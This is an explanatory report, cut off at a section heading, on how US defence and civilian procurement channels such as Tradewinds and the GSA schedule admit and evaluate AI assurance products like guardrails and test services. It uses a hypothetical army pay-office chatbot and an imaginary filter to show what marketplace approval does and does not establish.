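# How government procurement channels certify and select AI assurance tools

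## What AI assurance tools are and how governments buy them

AI assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that an AI system does what its makers claim and that its risks are acceptable. An assurance tool is a commercial product or service that tests, monitors, restricts or documents AI systems for this purpose. Government agencies buy these tools for the AI systems they run, often through the same standing contracts and online marketplaces that supply their laptops and cloud storage. The officials who run these channels check each product before admitting it, but what they check varies by channel.

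Suppose a military pay office runs a chatbot that answers soldiers' questions about allowances, and its staff want a filter to stop it from repeating abuse or giving out bank details. They find a product advertised as "Awardable", a status on Tradewinds, the US defence department's marketplace for AI products. The status means that a panel has passed the product's pitch video, but vendors present it as something close to approval. Preamble, an AI security firm with a product on the marketplace, announced that the status "underscores our readiness to meet the DoD's standards". A reader of that announcement could suppose that somebody had tested the product on abusive messages, attacked its servers or compared its price with a rival's. The word "approved" could refer to any of these checks, which are separate jobs requiring different skills.

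### Four kinds of product

The pay office wants a guardrail, which is software that inspects an AI model's inputs or outputs and blocks, changes or flags them. Many guardrails are themselves language models, trained to label messages as safe or unsafe. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform in which one such model both judges content and detects attempts to manipulate the chatbot it protects. The paper also reports that guard models, and the benchmarks used to score them, follow inconsistent policies. A buyer may therefore find that one product blocks a message that another allows, even though both are working as designed.

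A guardrail can fail by letting a harmful message pass or by blocking a harmless one, and a developer can often reduce one error by tolerating more of the other. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models and found that they balanced these errors very differently. Some, such as the ShieldGemma series, leaned heavily towards catching unsafe content and raised many false alarms. False alarms are easy to overlook in a sales demonstration, where the vendor shows the filter blocking harmful messages. In *Exstill* (2026), the developers of a guard model measured how often it and three others flagged harmless content. The rates ranged from 9.8%, for their own model, to 29.2%. Their model and one of the others scored within a point of each other on detecting harm, but the other flagged harmless content more than twice as often. If soldiers' questions resembled the test items, which they may not,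 a guard at the top of that range would block more than a quarter of ordinary questions about pay. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that errors are especially likely on ambiguous messages whose meaning depends on context. A widow's question about what the army pays after a suicide is an example of such a message.

An AI governance platform keeps an inventory of an organisation's AI systems, with their risks, approvals and compliance documents. The software firm SAS offers one called SAS AI Governance and Model Manager, which appears in *TSM Awardable Companies*, the Tradewinds marketplace's public list. From the pay office's entry in such a platform, an inspector could see who approved the chatbot, for what purpose and after which risk assessment. But somebody may switch on a system without registering it, and a chatbot with a complete and current file may still give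 soldiers wrong answers. A governance platform mainly holds evidence about process. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, argue that an assessor has to examine both the process by which people built a system and the outcomes it produces, and that few existing methods cover both.

AI security tools deal with deliberate attacks. An attacker may hide instructions in a document that a chatbot will read, tamper with the model's files, or coax private data out of it. Preamble says its platform protects against adversarial attacks and keeps models intact and data safe. When such a tool fails, the attack succeeds, quite possibly without anyone noticing. Attackers also adapt, so a good test result becomes weaker evidence within months.

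Security tools and guardrails overlap, as the two jobs of the OpenGuardrails model show. Marketplace headings do little to distinguish them, so a buyer has to read each entry rather than rely on the heading. Tradewinds lists the network firm F5's "Zero Trust for LLMs" under AI scaffolding (supporting infrastructure) and a "Bias Bounty Program" from the security firm Bugcrowd under cybersecurity. Its category with "AI Assurance" in the name includes an entry on metamaterial shielding for electromagnetic stealth.

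Test and evaluation services run a system under set conditions and measure the results against stated requirements. The customer mostly gets a report. MORSE Corp sells a product called Tulip, short for "Testing Users for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Performance". Another firm on the Tradewinds list, Circuit Breaker Labs, offers clinical safety evaluation of generative AI for suicide prevention. An evaluation fails when it produces a clean report on a system that then goes wrong in use, perhaps because the testers asked easy questions or the developer had seen the questions beforehand. This is the hardest of the four kinds of failure to detect, because a poor test looks the same as a good one until the system causes trouble, whereas a soldier wrongly blocked by a guardrail can complain. Kim and colleagues point out that most approaches to evaluating AI come without empirical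 evidence that using them has the intended effect, such as finding a system's faults, so a buyer cannot assume that the method behind a report has a record of working.

### The steps of a public purchase

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office, sets out how US federal agencies should buy AI. It excludes the intelligence agencies and AI that will form part of a national security system, but it would normally cover a chatbot for pay questions, which is office administration. The pay office first convenes a team with expertise in areas such as contracting, security, privacy and law. The team lists the risks and judges whether the AI is likely to be "high-impact", which means that its output would be the main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access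 to services. A chatbot that explains allowances probably is not high-impact, but one that decided who received them would be.

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, gives similar advice more briefly in GSA's *Buy SI*: define the problem before looking at products. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the official federal term for AI since an executive order of September 2026, as Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported.)

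The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires agencies, by default, to let every "responsible" firm bid. The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026) gives the usual reasons: competition lowers prices, raises quality and encourages new ideas, and an open contest lets the public see that agencies award contracts on merit rather than favouritism. The last reason is specific to government, where officials spend public money. Under the Act, a responsible firm must have adequate finances, the ability to meet the delivery schedule, a satisfactory performance record, a satisfactory integrity record, the necessary skills and organisation, the necessary equipment, and legal eligibility for the award. These seven conditions all describe the seller, so a firm could meet them and still offer a filter that doesn't work.

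The rule has large exceptions. In the 2025 fiscal year, agencies committed about $793 billion through contracts, and 35% of that went to contracts awarded without full and open competition.

Competitive procurement is also slow. The Congressional Research Service cites an official study of defence purchases between 2019 and 2022, in which high-value competitive procurements took an average of 322 days from solicitation to award. If a pay office waited that long for a filter, the vendor might be selling a different model by then. And when hundreds of offices want similar products but run separate competitions, they repeat much of the same work.

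Procurement vehicles exist to avoid that. A central body competes or negotiates terms once, signs contracts that fix no quantity, and lets many agencies buy under them. The law treats these later purchases as orders under an existing contract, so they do not need a full new competition. *Ineffective Management of GSA's Multiple Award Schedule Program* (1979), a critical report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes a form of this arrangement still recognisable today, in which many firms hold contracts for one product category, each at a negotiated minimum discount off its commercial prices, and an agency orders the product that suits it from the vendor. GSA says the programme took in more than $51.5 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. It expects agencies to hold a smaller competition among the contract holders when they order. Tradewinds serves a similar purpose with a library of what the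 *Tradewinds* page of the CDAO, the defence department's AI office, calls "post-competition, readily-awardable pitch videos".

Some of these rules may soon change. In June 2026, Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reported on proposals to rewrite the competition and planning requirements in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, describes a second round in September that covered 16 more parts of the regulation. The changes were still proposals at that point.

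Once a product is listed on a contract vehicle, an agency may order it. The seller does not have to be the firm that made it. For several of the best-known chatbots, GSA directs buyers to a reseller, a company that holds the government contract and sells other firms' products through it.

Vought wants testing to start before the pay office commits money by placing an order. Agencies must try out proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable" while they are still choosing, and the contract must let them keep evaluating afterwards. For an independent evaluation, the agency must use data it has defined itself, which should be inaccessible to the vendor and as close as possible to what the system will handle in use. For the pay office, that means real questions from soldiers, with the names removed, that the vendor has never seen. A less strict option is to let the vendor run the tests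 if officials watch closely and, where practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce.

Before the filter goes live, an agency official must grant an authorization to operate (ATO), a formal decision to accept the security risk of running the system. For cloud products, much of the security assessment may already have been done through FedRAMP, the federal programme for assessing cloud services.

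Acceptance is the buyer's confirmation that the vendor has delivered what the contract promised. Vought's memorandum does not define this step for AI, so how strict it is depends on how the pay office wrote its requirements. If the contract requires only "a content filter", the vendor can satisfy it by delivering any filter. The office can make acceptance depend on a test the product could fail by requiring a filter that stops, say, at least 95 in 100 abusive messages from the office's hidden test set and no more than 2 in 100 ordinary questions.

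Monitoring lasts as long as the contract. Vought suggests quarterly or biannual evaluations, and encourages agencies to require that vendors meet performance standards before installing a new version, or restore the old one if the new one falls short. Without such terms, the version of the filter that the pay office tested in March could be replaced by September.

### Listing, order and deployment

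A listing means agencies can buy a product, an order means an agency has bought it, and deployment means it is running on a live system. Publicity tends to conflate the three, though they can differ greatly.

Tradewinds illustrates the first gap. The marketplace held 395 awardable products in September 2024, according to its own review of the year. Its undated *Awarded Solutions* page lists 42 contract awards, five of them for a single product, Scale AI's Donovan. Only two of the 42, MORSE's Tulip and a product for "AI-powered contracting", are in the AI assurance category. F5 and Preamble do not appear. Either firm may still have sold to the government, through a classified award, which the page would omit, or by another route, but their marketplace listings alone are not evidence of a sale. GSA's programme has the same gap. In March 2025, GSA announced that it would let catalogue contracts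 expire if they failed to reach a minimum level of sales, a policy that makes sense only if some listed firms sell very little.

The second gap, between ordering a product and fully using it, is harder to see from outside. An order shows only that one buyer thought the product worth paying for, for one purpose. An agency can order a guardrail for a trial with twenty users, or buy a licence and then wait months for authorization to operate (ATO). Even a deployed product may only record suspicious messages without blocking them.

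### Five questions to ask of any approval

When a vendor says that government has approved its product, the claim could answer any of five questions.

1. May the firm sell? This concerns the seller's finances, record and legal standing.
2. Is the price fair? An official can settle this by comparing price lists and discounts, without ever switching the product on.
3. Is the service secure? The issue here is whether outsiders can break into the service or steal the data that passes through it. A guardrail can run on very well defended servers and still miss most of the abuse it reads.
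4. Does the product work as claimed? Somebody has to take the vendor's statement, turn it into a test and run the test.
5. Does it work for this use? The pay office needs results on soldiers' questions, in the languages and slang that soldiers use, under its own policy about what the chatbot may discuss.

A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the next. Even the last two can have different answers. A filter may perform as advertised on public benchmarks but do badly on questions about pay, while another that falls short of its advertising may still be good enough for a chatbot with a narrow job. The first three questions can have the same answer for every agency that uses a vehicle, so a central body can usefully settle much of them once. The fourth could also have a shared answer if somebody paid for the test and published the result. The pay office has to answer the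 fifth, because only its staff know what soldiers ask and which mistakes would harm them.

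## How the US defence marketplace assesses a product

The filter the pay office found became Awardable because its maker submitted a video of up to five minutes and a panel rated it well. Tradewinds has worked this way since November 2022. The CDAO runs it with an outside manager, the Applied Research Institute (ARI), and sets the rules for vendors in a document it revises often. Version 9.4, the CDAO's *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace Announcement* (2025), took effect in September 2025. Version 10.0 replaced it on 1 May 2026 and runs until the end of May 2027. The CDAO told vendors that it had updated "several areas" in its notice introducing the new version, *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace* (2026).

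### From video to listing

Under version 9.4, a submission consists of one video about one product, plus an online form. Neither may contain classified or proprietary information. In the video, the vendor must describe a problem, explain how the product solves it, argue that it improves on what the department uses now, and outline how the firm charges. A vendor with a mature product must also include a demonstration, or a case study if it sells a service. The vendor chooses and films this demonstration, so a guardrail maker can show only abusive messages that its filter stops and leave out those it misses.

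Marketplace staff check each submission for compliance, usually within one working day. They make sure the video plays, lasts no more than five minutes and has audible sound and legible charts. They look for forbidden markings and gaps in the form, and check the firm's stated size against the government's register of contractors. They also confirm the vendor has covered the required topics and the product fits one of the marketplace's focus areas. A vendor that fails can fix the fault and resubmit. The CDAO says running over five minutes is the main reason for rejection.

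The videos that pass go to a panel, which assesses them the following month. Each panel has at least three members, with at least one each from government, industry and a university. According to Tradewinds' *Frequently Asked Questions*, staff match reviewers to submissions by expertise, and the pool includes technical specialists and people who know how the department buys. The reviewers rate the video against a published rubric and write up their reasons. They may contact the vendor to clarify a point. They then make a recommendation to a Government Selecting Official, who decides whether the product is awardable. Vendors should hear within 30 days of the end of the month in which they submitted.

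In Tradewinds' *Year in Review FY2024*, Richard Hartman, whose Air Force energy office used the same process for a special call, praised the scoring system. Hartman could see where evaluators disagreed, and a discussion followed before the final decision. Informed people therefore review each product and can reject it, but none of them has to install it, send it a message or watch it run outside the vendor's video.

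The panel's industry member needs to understand guardrails, so may well work for a firm that sells them, which would create a conflict of interest. The CDAO forbids assessors to rate their own products or those of any firm in which they have a financial interest. Assessors must sign a statement accepting this rule, take government ethics training and work under non-disclosure agreements. They may still rate a competitor's product. The office considers this a smaller risk because the submissions contain no trade secrets, the rubric is public, the panel has other members and an official makes the final decision. It monitors assessors for inconsistent ratings to address the remaining risk.

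That monitoring should catch an assessor who marks everything harshly, but it seems less likely to catch one who marks down a single rival once. The vendor would also struggle to detect this, because Tradewinds does not reveal who the assessors were. A vendor can still dispute a rating with the selecting official.

An awardable product goes into a library that anyone with a government email account can search. Tradewinds also publishes a list, but it gives only each company's name, the product's title and its focus area, without the video or the panel's comments. Several assurance products have reached the library, including Preamble's security platform, HiddenLayer's security software for AI models, and Guardrail Technologies' controls on what AI systems may do. Readers of the public list cannot tell from the title what some products do, such as IESE's SQUID.

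The focus areas are of limited help in finding such products. In 2024 they included one for AI assurance and two for "responsible AI", but by version 9.4 the headings no longer used those terms. Adversarial testing and evaluation came under "AI/ML Scaffolding", and tools for tracking compliance with laws and policies had a separate area. Vendors choose the area themselves, and their choice does not affect the assessment.

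### What the assessors score

Assessors rate a product Marginal, Acceptable, Good or Outstanding on each of the four criteria in the version 9.4 rubric. The rubric sets no pass mark and gives the ratings no numerical values, so a worked example has to assume some, such as one point for Marginal and four for Outstanding.

Parapet is an imaginary guardrail. Its maker opens the product's video with a precise account of chatbots leaking personal data across the department. The maker explains how Parapet uses a language model to label each message, and cites its own test, in which Parapet caught 96% of the abusive messages in a public benchmark. It also names the cloud service Parapet depends on, compares the product with simple keyword filters and mentions two companies that already pay for it. A panel might score the video like this.

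| Criterion | Weight | What the video offers | Rating | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the Problem | 15% | Precise account of the problem and its scale | Outstanding (4) | 0.60 |
| Accelerating the Mission | 40% | Credible explanation, cited benchmark result, plan for the cloud service | Good (3) | 1.20 |
| Advancing the State of the Art | 35% | Clear comparison with keyword filters, some evidence of use | Good (3) | 1.05 |
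| Business Model | 10% | Licence fee per user, two paying customers | Outstanding (4) | 0.40 |
| Total | 100% | | | 3.25 out of 4 |

The assessors rate the evidence as the vendor presents it. If Parapet's maker had cited no benchmark and offered little else to support its claims, they would probably have lowered both of the heavier criteria to Acceptable, and the total would have fallen to 2.50. But Parapet would still score 3.25 if soldiers' slang looked nothing like the benchmark and the product missed half of the abuse that soldiers actually write. A competitor that caught nearly all of that abuse and had an equally good video would get the same score.

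No share of the weight goes to evidence of performance alone. The criteria covering the problem and the business model carry 25% of the weight and have almost no bearing on whether the product works. The other 75% goes to criteria under which the panel weighs evidence alongside other factors. Under Accelerating the Mission, the panel also considers how clearly the vendor explains the product, how well the product fits a focus area and what other technology it needs. Under Advancing the State of the Art, the panel also considers novelty and the case for choosing the product over alternatives. An independent test report might raise a vendor's rating from Good to Outstanding, but the panel can award Outstanding without one, since the rubric calls only for relevant and "properly cited" data.

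An older rubric, in the CDAO's *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace Customer Handbook* (2023), put even less weight on data. It gave 5% to the introduction, 10% to the problem, 10% to the description of the product, 30% to its value to the department, 35% to technical viability and 10% to the quality of the pitch and its data. A seventh heading, the maturity of the innovation, carried 0%, although assessors still estimated how mature the product was and judged whether the vendor had been realistic about it.

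Assessors rated two parts of the value heading on the assumption that the product would work. They gave the top rating for operational impact if the product would bring radical improvement "if successful", and the top rating for scale if a "fully deployed, mature solution" could affect the whole department. Technical viability was more closely related to performance. A vendor earned the best rating for scientific feasibility by giving a "convincing scientific basis" for its approach. But a product can perform badly even when its approach is sound. Training a language model to recognise abuse is a sound approach, for example, but the guard models that use it differ widely in how many harmless messages they block.

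Parapet would have done well in 2023 too. On the same scale of one to four points, with equal weight for each part of a heading, it would have scored 3.30 if it got top marks for its introduction, problem, potential scale and pitch, and the second-best mark everywhere else. Removing every figure from the video would have cut its data rating from three points to one. Data made up half of a heading worth 10%, so the total would have fallen by only a tenth of a point, to 3.20. Strict assessors might have taken off more under technical viability, though that heading did not mention data. Version 9.4 is better in this respect because it moved data from the pitch heading to the criterion with the most weight.

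### What the panel does not consider

The form that comes with the video collects a good deal of information that the assessors do not use. For example, vendors must state their product's technology readiness level, on a scale from 1 (basic principles on paper) to 9 (a system that has worked in real missions). The CDAO does not use this level to decide whether a product is awardable, but buyers can use it to match the product with the right sort of funding. This makes sense for a marketplace that wants research ideas as well as finished software, but it means that an awardable guardrail may be a laboratory prototype or a product with years of use, and buyers have to check the vendor's own rating to find out which.

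The CDAO gives a different impression in its public invitation to vendors, *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace*, where it promises to assess products "for fit and readiness". The page refers vendors to the official announcement for the evaluation process, so the announcement is the better guide to what panels do.

The form also has security fields for the firm's clearance, any foreign ownership, and whether the product has an authorization to operate or FedRAMP status. These fields are there to inform future buyers, and the panel does not consider them when rating the product.

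Price plays almost no part in the assessment. The assessors consider how a firm charges, but the office tells vendors not to submit non-public rates. A firm can submit a video without being in the government's register of contractors, though the buyer must verify its registration before placing a purchase order.

Most importantly, the panel assesses products without a particular buyer in mind. In explaining its conflict-of-interest rules, the office says that panels do not assess products "against a specific requirement" but on whether they could support future needs. No military pay office, for example, has told the panel what its soldiers ask or how many false alarms it would tolerate. Of the questions a buyer might ask, the panel comes closest to answering whether the product works as claimed, but it judges only whether the claim is plausible.

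Some products skip the panel. The marketplace has a separate section for work that has already won an award from one of two federal research programmes for small firms, Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) and Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR). Because these firms competed for their awards, agencies can legally buy the results without another competition, and the CDAO therefore requires no further assessment. ARI performs a compliance check much like the one for ordinary submissions and adds the product to the library. Under the announcement, firms with an award from any of the three phases are eligible, and so are firms with a letter saying that an agency selected but did not fund them. A guardrail can therefore enter the library on the basis of an early research proposal that a different agency judged, perhaps years ago.

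A second aisle is for prototypes that the department has already paid for, and it also has only a compliance check. The vendor must upload a document from the agency showing that it awarded the project competitively and that the vendor completed it successfully. How much this proves depends on what the project required, but it is evidence that a customer used the prototype and was satisfied, which an ordinary video does not give a panel.

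### Why a buyer can skip the competition

Tradewinds calls its videos "post-competition". In an ordinary competition, an agency publishes a requirement, firms bid to meet it, and officials compare the bids. In the marketplace, the open call replaces the published requirement and the panel's assessment replaces the comparison, both before a buyer appears. The buyer can then negotiate with a single vendor, and the CDAO's *Acquisition Guide* (2025) explains that the buyer does not have to write the justification normally needed for a purchase without competition.

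Several laws make this possible. The clearest is section 3458 of the U.S. Code's title on the armed forces, *Authority to acquire innovative commercial products and commercial services using general solicitation*. It lets the defence department buy commercial products through a "competitive selection of proposals" after a general call and a review. Under the same section, this method counts as a competitive procedure in defence purchasing law. Sections 4021 and 4022 allow flexible agreements for research and for prototypes, and section 4022 requires competition only "to the maximum extent practicable". The purchasing regulations have a matching route for research contracts. The CDAO wrote its open call to satisfy all of these rules, so that a buyer can choose whichever route suits the purchase.

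A buyer who uses section 3458 must agree a fixed price. The research route in the regulations requires money from the research budget, which a pay office is unlikely to have. Only an official with special authority can sign a prototype agreement, and the project must be a prototype that improves the department's effectiveness or its equipment.

The process is competitive only in a limited sense. Any firm may enter, and qualified people apply public criteria, which guards against favouritism. But the panel rates each video against the rubric, and the procedure doesn't require it to compare one guardrail with another or limit how many it can accept. Twenty similar filters could all receive post-competition status, and the buyer could choose any of them.

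Congress loosened the law further in 2025. Section 3458 used to cover only "innovative" commercial products and required peer review. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the section now covers commercial products generally, along with other items that need no significant development, and the review may be peer, technical or operational, as appropriate. Congress also removed the requirement for a special written determination for contracts above $100 million. The broader coverage probably explains why the CDAO asked for "new and novel" technology in version 9.4 of the open call but simply invites solutions in its 2026 notice for version 10.0.

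### From listing to contract

The panel's approval satisfies the competition requirement, but nearly everything else is left to the buyer. Under the steps in the CDAO's guide, a buyer who likes a video asks Tradewinds for the vendor's submission and the panel's written assessment, then works out with colleagues what the product has to do. The buyer and the vendor agree on the scope of work and the deliverables. A contracting officer has to find the price fair and reasonable, and further approvals depend on the type and size of the contract. According to the guide, many officers have settled scope and price by email.

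The office encourages buyers to talk to vendors early, and to ask early about authorization to operate if the purchase will need it. Buyers may ask for a demonstration at any stage. A demonstration would be the pay office's first chance to choose the messages itself. If it spent an hour running soldiers' real questions through the filter, it would learn things the panel could not have known.

The guide's list of documents for a purchase order includes market research, the panel's evaluation, an agreement on scope and price, a statement of work and proof of funding, but no test result. An officer could therefore complete this list for a guardrail that nobody in the department had ever run. Other rules may require testing, and Vought's memorandum expects testing before purchase for the AI it covers.

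The sample agreement in the CDAO's 2023 customer handbook puts testing later still. It is a template for a prototype project, and the only milestone it fills in pays the vendor $100,000 for delivering a test and evaluation plan, with all the required content, within 30 days of the award. This order is reasonable for a prototype, since there may be nothing to test when the parties sign, but a buyer who followed it for a finished guardrail would choose the product a month before deciding how to judge it. The template leaves its other milestones blank, so a buyer could add one that withholds most of the money until the product passes its tests.

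The listing can also stay up after the product has changed from what the panel saw. Tradewinds does not let vendors edit a video after submission. A vendor that wants to present new features must submit a new video for assessment, and may keep the old one up in the meantime. But the rule covers only the video, so a guardrail maker can replace the model inside its product and leave the same video in place. A buyer should ask which version the video shows.

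### How many products pass

Tradewinds publishes running totals of submissions and awardable products. The 2024 figures come from its review of that year, and the later figures come from the marketplace's main page, the CDAO's *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace*.

| Date | Awardable | Submitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 395 | 967 | 41% |
| November 2025 | 836 | 2,384 | 35% |

In the 14 months between the first and second rows, the marketplace gained 441 awardable products from 1,417 submissions, a rate of roughly 31%. On these figures the panels are selective, since about two in three submissions do not lead to a listing.

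A product's chance of eventually getting in is better than one in three, because its vendor can resubmit as often as it likes while the call is open. Suppose 100 firms each submit one product and 35% of submissions pass in each round. In the first round, 35 get in. The other 65 try again and about 23 succeed. The remaining 42 try a third time and about 15 succeed. By then, 73 of the 100 products are in the library after 207 submissions, so the pass rate per submission is still 35%. The published rate would be the same whether most rejected vendors gave up or nearly all of them eventually got in by resubmitting.

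Real attempts are not independent in this way. Products that fail once are probably weaker on average, which lowers their chances the next time, but feedback tends to raise them. Every vendor receives the panel's ratings and comments, and unsuccessful ones can book a session with marketplace staff to plan a resubmission with what the CDAO calls "a higher likelihood" of success. Staff held 269 advice sessions of all kinds in the 2024 fiscal year. One vendor, Elsa Velazquez, wrote in Tradewinds' review that the suggestions matched advice from a sales coach. This helps a small firm with a good product and a muddled pitch, but it also means that a rejected product can become awardable without being changed.

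Tradewinds' review gives 967 as the number of submissions in one place and the number of "innovative vendors" in another. These are unlikely both to be right, since a firm may submit several videos. If the totals count each product once, regardless of how many times it was submitted, 35% is already close to the eventual rate. The totals do not show how many submissions failed on length or format, how many were still waiting for a panel, or how many awardable products came through the aisles that have no panel. Vendors can also withdraw their videos, which would lower the number of awardable products even if no panel had rejected them. The totals are not broken down by product type, so outsiders cannot tell whether panels are stricter with guardrails than with drone software.

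They also do not show how many of the listed products anyone has bought. The unclassified awards that Tradewinds publishes include none for HiddenLayer, Guardrail Technologies, IESE or Preamble. MORSE has a published award for a project to modernise test and evaluation, in addition to the one for Tulip.

### The case for leaving tests to the buyer

The marketplace exists mainly to save time, and it seems to succeed. In the 2024 fiscal year its awards took an average of 51 days. High-value competitive defence purchases took 322 days, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the comparison is unfair because that figure counts from a solicitation, which a Tradewinds buyer does not have to issue, and because many Tradewinds awards were small pilots. Even so, the marketplace does save time. Macro Solutions, for example, which sells a tool for modernising old code, received awardable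 status about a month after submitting, heard from an Air Force customer within days and later won a contract.

Speed matters more for AI than for most purchases. In Tradewinds' review, Jeremie Harris, who runs the AI firm Gladstone, describes a $50,000 contract that let the company build an early GPT-4 application for the Air Force. Gladstone built five applications in a few months and threw away two. Harris argues that one success pays for dozens of failed attempts. This is a good argument for small purchases where failure is cheap and visible, but it applies less well to a guardrail, which can fail unnoticed while people rely on it.

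The second benefit is access for new firms. A five-minute video costs far less to produce than a full bid, and a small company gets expert comments on it whatever the result. Shawnna Hoffman, president of Guardrail, wrote that the evaluators' feedback had been "invaluable" to a small, women-owned business. In the 2024 fiscal year, 88% of awards went to "non-traditional" vendors. These vendors are not necessarily small or new, because the label depends on whether a firm has recently held defence contracts under the full federal cost accounting standards. Palantir and Scale AI, both established defence suppliers, account for 12 of the 42 entries on the published awards page.

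There is also a principled reason for the panel not to test products before admitting them. To test every guardrail, it would have to choose the messages, the languages and the acceptable rate of false alarms, and its choices would suit some buyers and mislead others. The results would go out of date as vendors changed their models, and testing thousands of submissions would bring back much of the delay that the marketplace was meant to remove. On this view, the panel should screen out clearly unsuitable products and let each buyer test the few it is seriously considering.

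Other parts of government have similar marketplaces. Platform One, an Air Force software programme, runs one that also uses pitch videos. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, has set up another, in which experts assess submissions every 30 days and those judged "awardable" become available to buyers. Government users were due to get access to the first products in IARPA's marketplace in September 2026.

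The argument depends on buyers doing the tests, and the design gives them some reason not to. Michelle Adams, a former Navy and CIA contracting officer who now works for a vendor, wrote in the same review that competition and technical evaluation are the two slowest parts of any purchase, and that Tradewinds has completed both. Buyers do receive a written technical evaluation, which may be enough for some purchases. But a pay office that used it in place of its own evaluation of a filter would be relying on three people's opinion of a video. A small fix would be for the panel's report to state which of the vendor's performance claims are based on independent tests, so that the next buyer knows which claims still need testing.

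## How a product gets onto civilian catalogue contracts

Civilian and military offices can both order from the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's main catalogue programme. GSA examines the firm and its prices, but the agency placing an order has to find out whether the product works. A Tradewinds panel, by contrast, judges a product's pitch and leaves the seller's finances and the price to the buyer.

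The maker of an assurance tool can either win a Schedule contract itself or have a reseller add the tool to a contract the reseller already holds.

### What GSA asks of a firm

GSA invites offers from firms through the programme's solicitation, which it keeps open all the time and revises every few months. The rules for offers are in GSA's *SCP-FSS-001 Instructions Applicable to All Offerors* (2026), a draft for the September 2026 revision. An offer can succeed if the firm is responsible, the offer meets every requirement and is "technically acceptable", and the prices are fair and reasonable. GSA sets out four technical factors, all of which describe the company rather than the product. An earlier version of the solicitation, GSA's *Multiple Award Schedule* (2025), had the same four factors.

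Suppose the maker of Parapet, the imaginary guardrail, applies for its own contract. One of its employees takes a free training course of about four hours and completes a self-assessment. The firm registers as a government contractor, submits two years of financial statements and explains any losses. It also identifies its product's country of origin, because every product must comply with the Trade Agreements Act. GSA forbids brochures and other marketing material, so the firm could not submit the video it sent to Tradewinds.

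The maker then addresses the technical factors. For corporate experience, it must have been in business for at least two years and must describe its staff, accounting controls and plans for marketing to federal agencies. For past performance, it points to three reports in the government's database of contractor assessments, or names three customers from the past three years and has each fill in a questionnaire. For quality control, it explains its internal review procedures and how it handles problems. GSA wants only one such explanation, however many products the firm offers.

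The fourth factor, relevant project experience, applies only to services. For each category of service it offers, a testing firm must describe a project that the customer accepted, including the methods, timetable and results. GSA therefore asks for more evidence from a company that tests guardrails than from one that makes them. But a customer can accept a test report without learning what the testers missed.

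None of these factors requires a benchmark result, a demonstration or a copy of the software. Customer references come closest to evidence of performance, since a customer whose filter let abuse through might mention it, and GSA may call to ask. But a firm that relies on references chooses the customers, and GSA uses their answers to judge whether the firm can carry out a contract.

Each category of the catalogue also has its own attachment with extra criteria. GSA has planned to move at least one of these checks to the buyer. One of the changes GSA (2026) proposed for April 2026 would drop the accountancy licence and peer review requirements for firms that sell auditing, and instead encourage agencies to verify the licence when they place an order. Of the older trades in the catalogue, auditing is the closest to AI assurance, so GSA may treat a similar requirement for AI testers the same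 way.

The September draft also includes a supply-chain risk review, which covers the product as well as the firm. GSA looks at who owns and controls the firm, where its products come from and whether any supplier has links to a prohibited entity. It may use commercial screening tools as well as government sources, and it can remove a firm whose risks it considers unacceptable. The review could matter a good deal for a guardrail built on someone else's language model, but it would not measure how many abusive messages the guardrail catches.

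### What a fair price leaves out

A GSA contracting officer reviews the proposed prices. In 2025, some firms still had to show how their offer compared with their best commercial customer's price. Under the newer rules, every contractor reports its sales details, and GSA uses data it already holds before asking a firm for more. This approach should work well for a laptop, because many firms sell it under the same part number. A guardrail is harder to price, because its real cost to an agency depends on the mistakes it makes.

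Suppose one filter costs the pay office $3,000 a month and another costs $5,000, and an officer has found both prices fair compared with earlier sales. Soldiers send 10,000 ordinary questions a month. The cheaper filter wrongly blocks 20% of them and the more expensive one 5%, a difference of 1,500 questions. If a clerk needs five minutes to sort out each blocked question, the extra 1,500 take 125 hours, or $5,000 at $40 an hour. After subtracting the $2,000 saved on price, the cheaper filter costs the office $3,000 a month more, which nobody could have worked out from a price list.

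An award thus means that GSA has judged the firm responsible, its offer acceptable and its prices fair. The instructions do not describe the award as an endorsement of a product. They cover only the offer, not how a contractor may later use GSA's name in advertising.

As on Tradewinds, the product can change after the award. In its draft changes for September, GSA (2026) proposed barring sellers from substituting one product for another without the buyer's written consent. The rule is clear for goods like office chairs, but it is less clear whether a guardrail maker is substituting a product when it replaces the model inside its service and keeps the same name and part number.

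### How a reseller adds a product

A young company may have to use a reseller. GSA lets firms with less than two years' experience apply through Startup Springboard, but has restricted it to participants in FASt Lane, a faster review for products that an agency has asked for. An AI firm founded 18 months ago without an agency sponsor therefore cannot get its own Schedule contract. It can still reach the catalogue through a reseller in five steps.

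1. The maker signs an agreement with a reseller. Carahsoft, a large one in Virginia, often calls its own role in these agreements "Master Government Aggregator".
2. The maker confirms that the reseller may sell the product. GSA runs a portal where makers record their authorised sellers. If the maker does not use it, the reseller of an IT product needs a Letter of Supply from the maker.
3. The reseller asks GSA to modify its contract, giving a price for the new item. A contracting officer decides whether to accept it, presumably with the same tests of scope, origin and price that apply to a full offer.
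4. The reseller uploads the item's details to GSA Advantage, the online catalogue.
5. An agency orders from the reseller or one of its partners. The price includes a fee of 0.75% that funds the programme, and the reseller reports the sale to GSA.

GSA checked the reseller's accounts and customer references when it awarded the reseller's contract, but the maker never submits its own. A guardrail firm with no customers could therefore appear in the catalogue based on work that Carahsoft did for somebody else. GSA does learn that the product comes from its maker through an authorised seller, which helps protect against counterfeits and grey-market software.

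A reseller has commercial reasons to turn away products that would embarrass it, and may look closely at a supplier before signing. But carrying more products also lets it fill more orders and earn more money. So an agency that assumes the reseller has tested a guardrail should ask to see the results.

### Four assurance products in 2026

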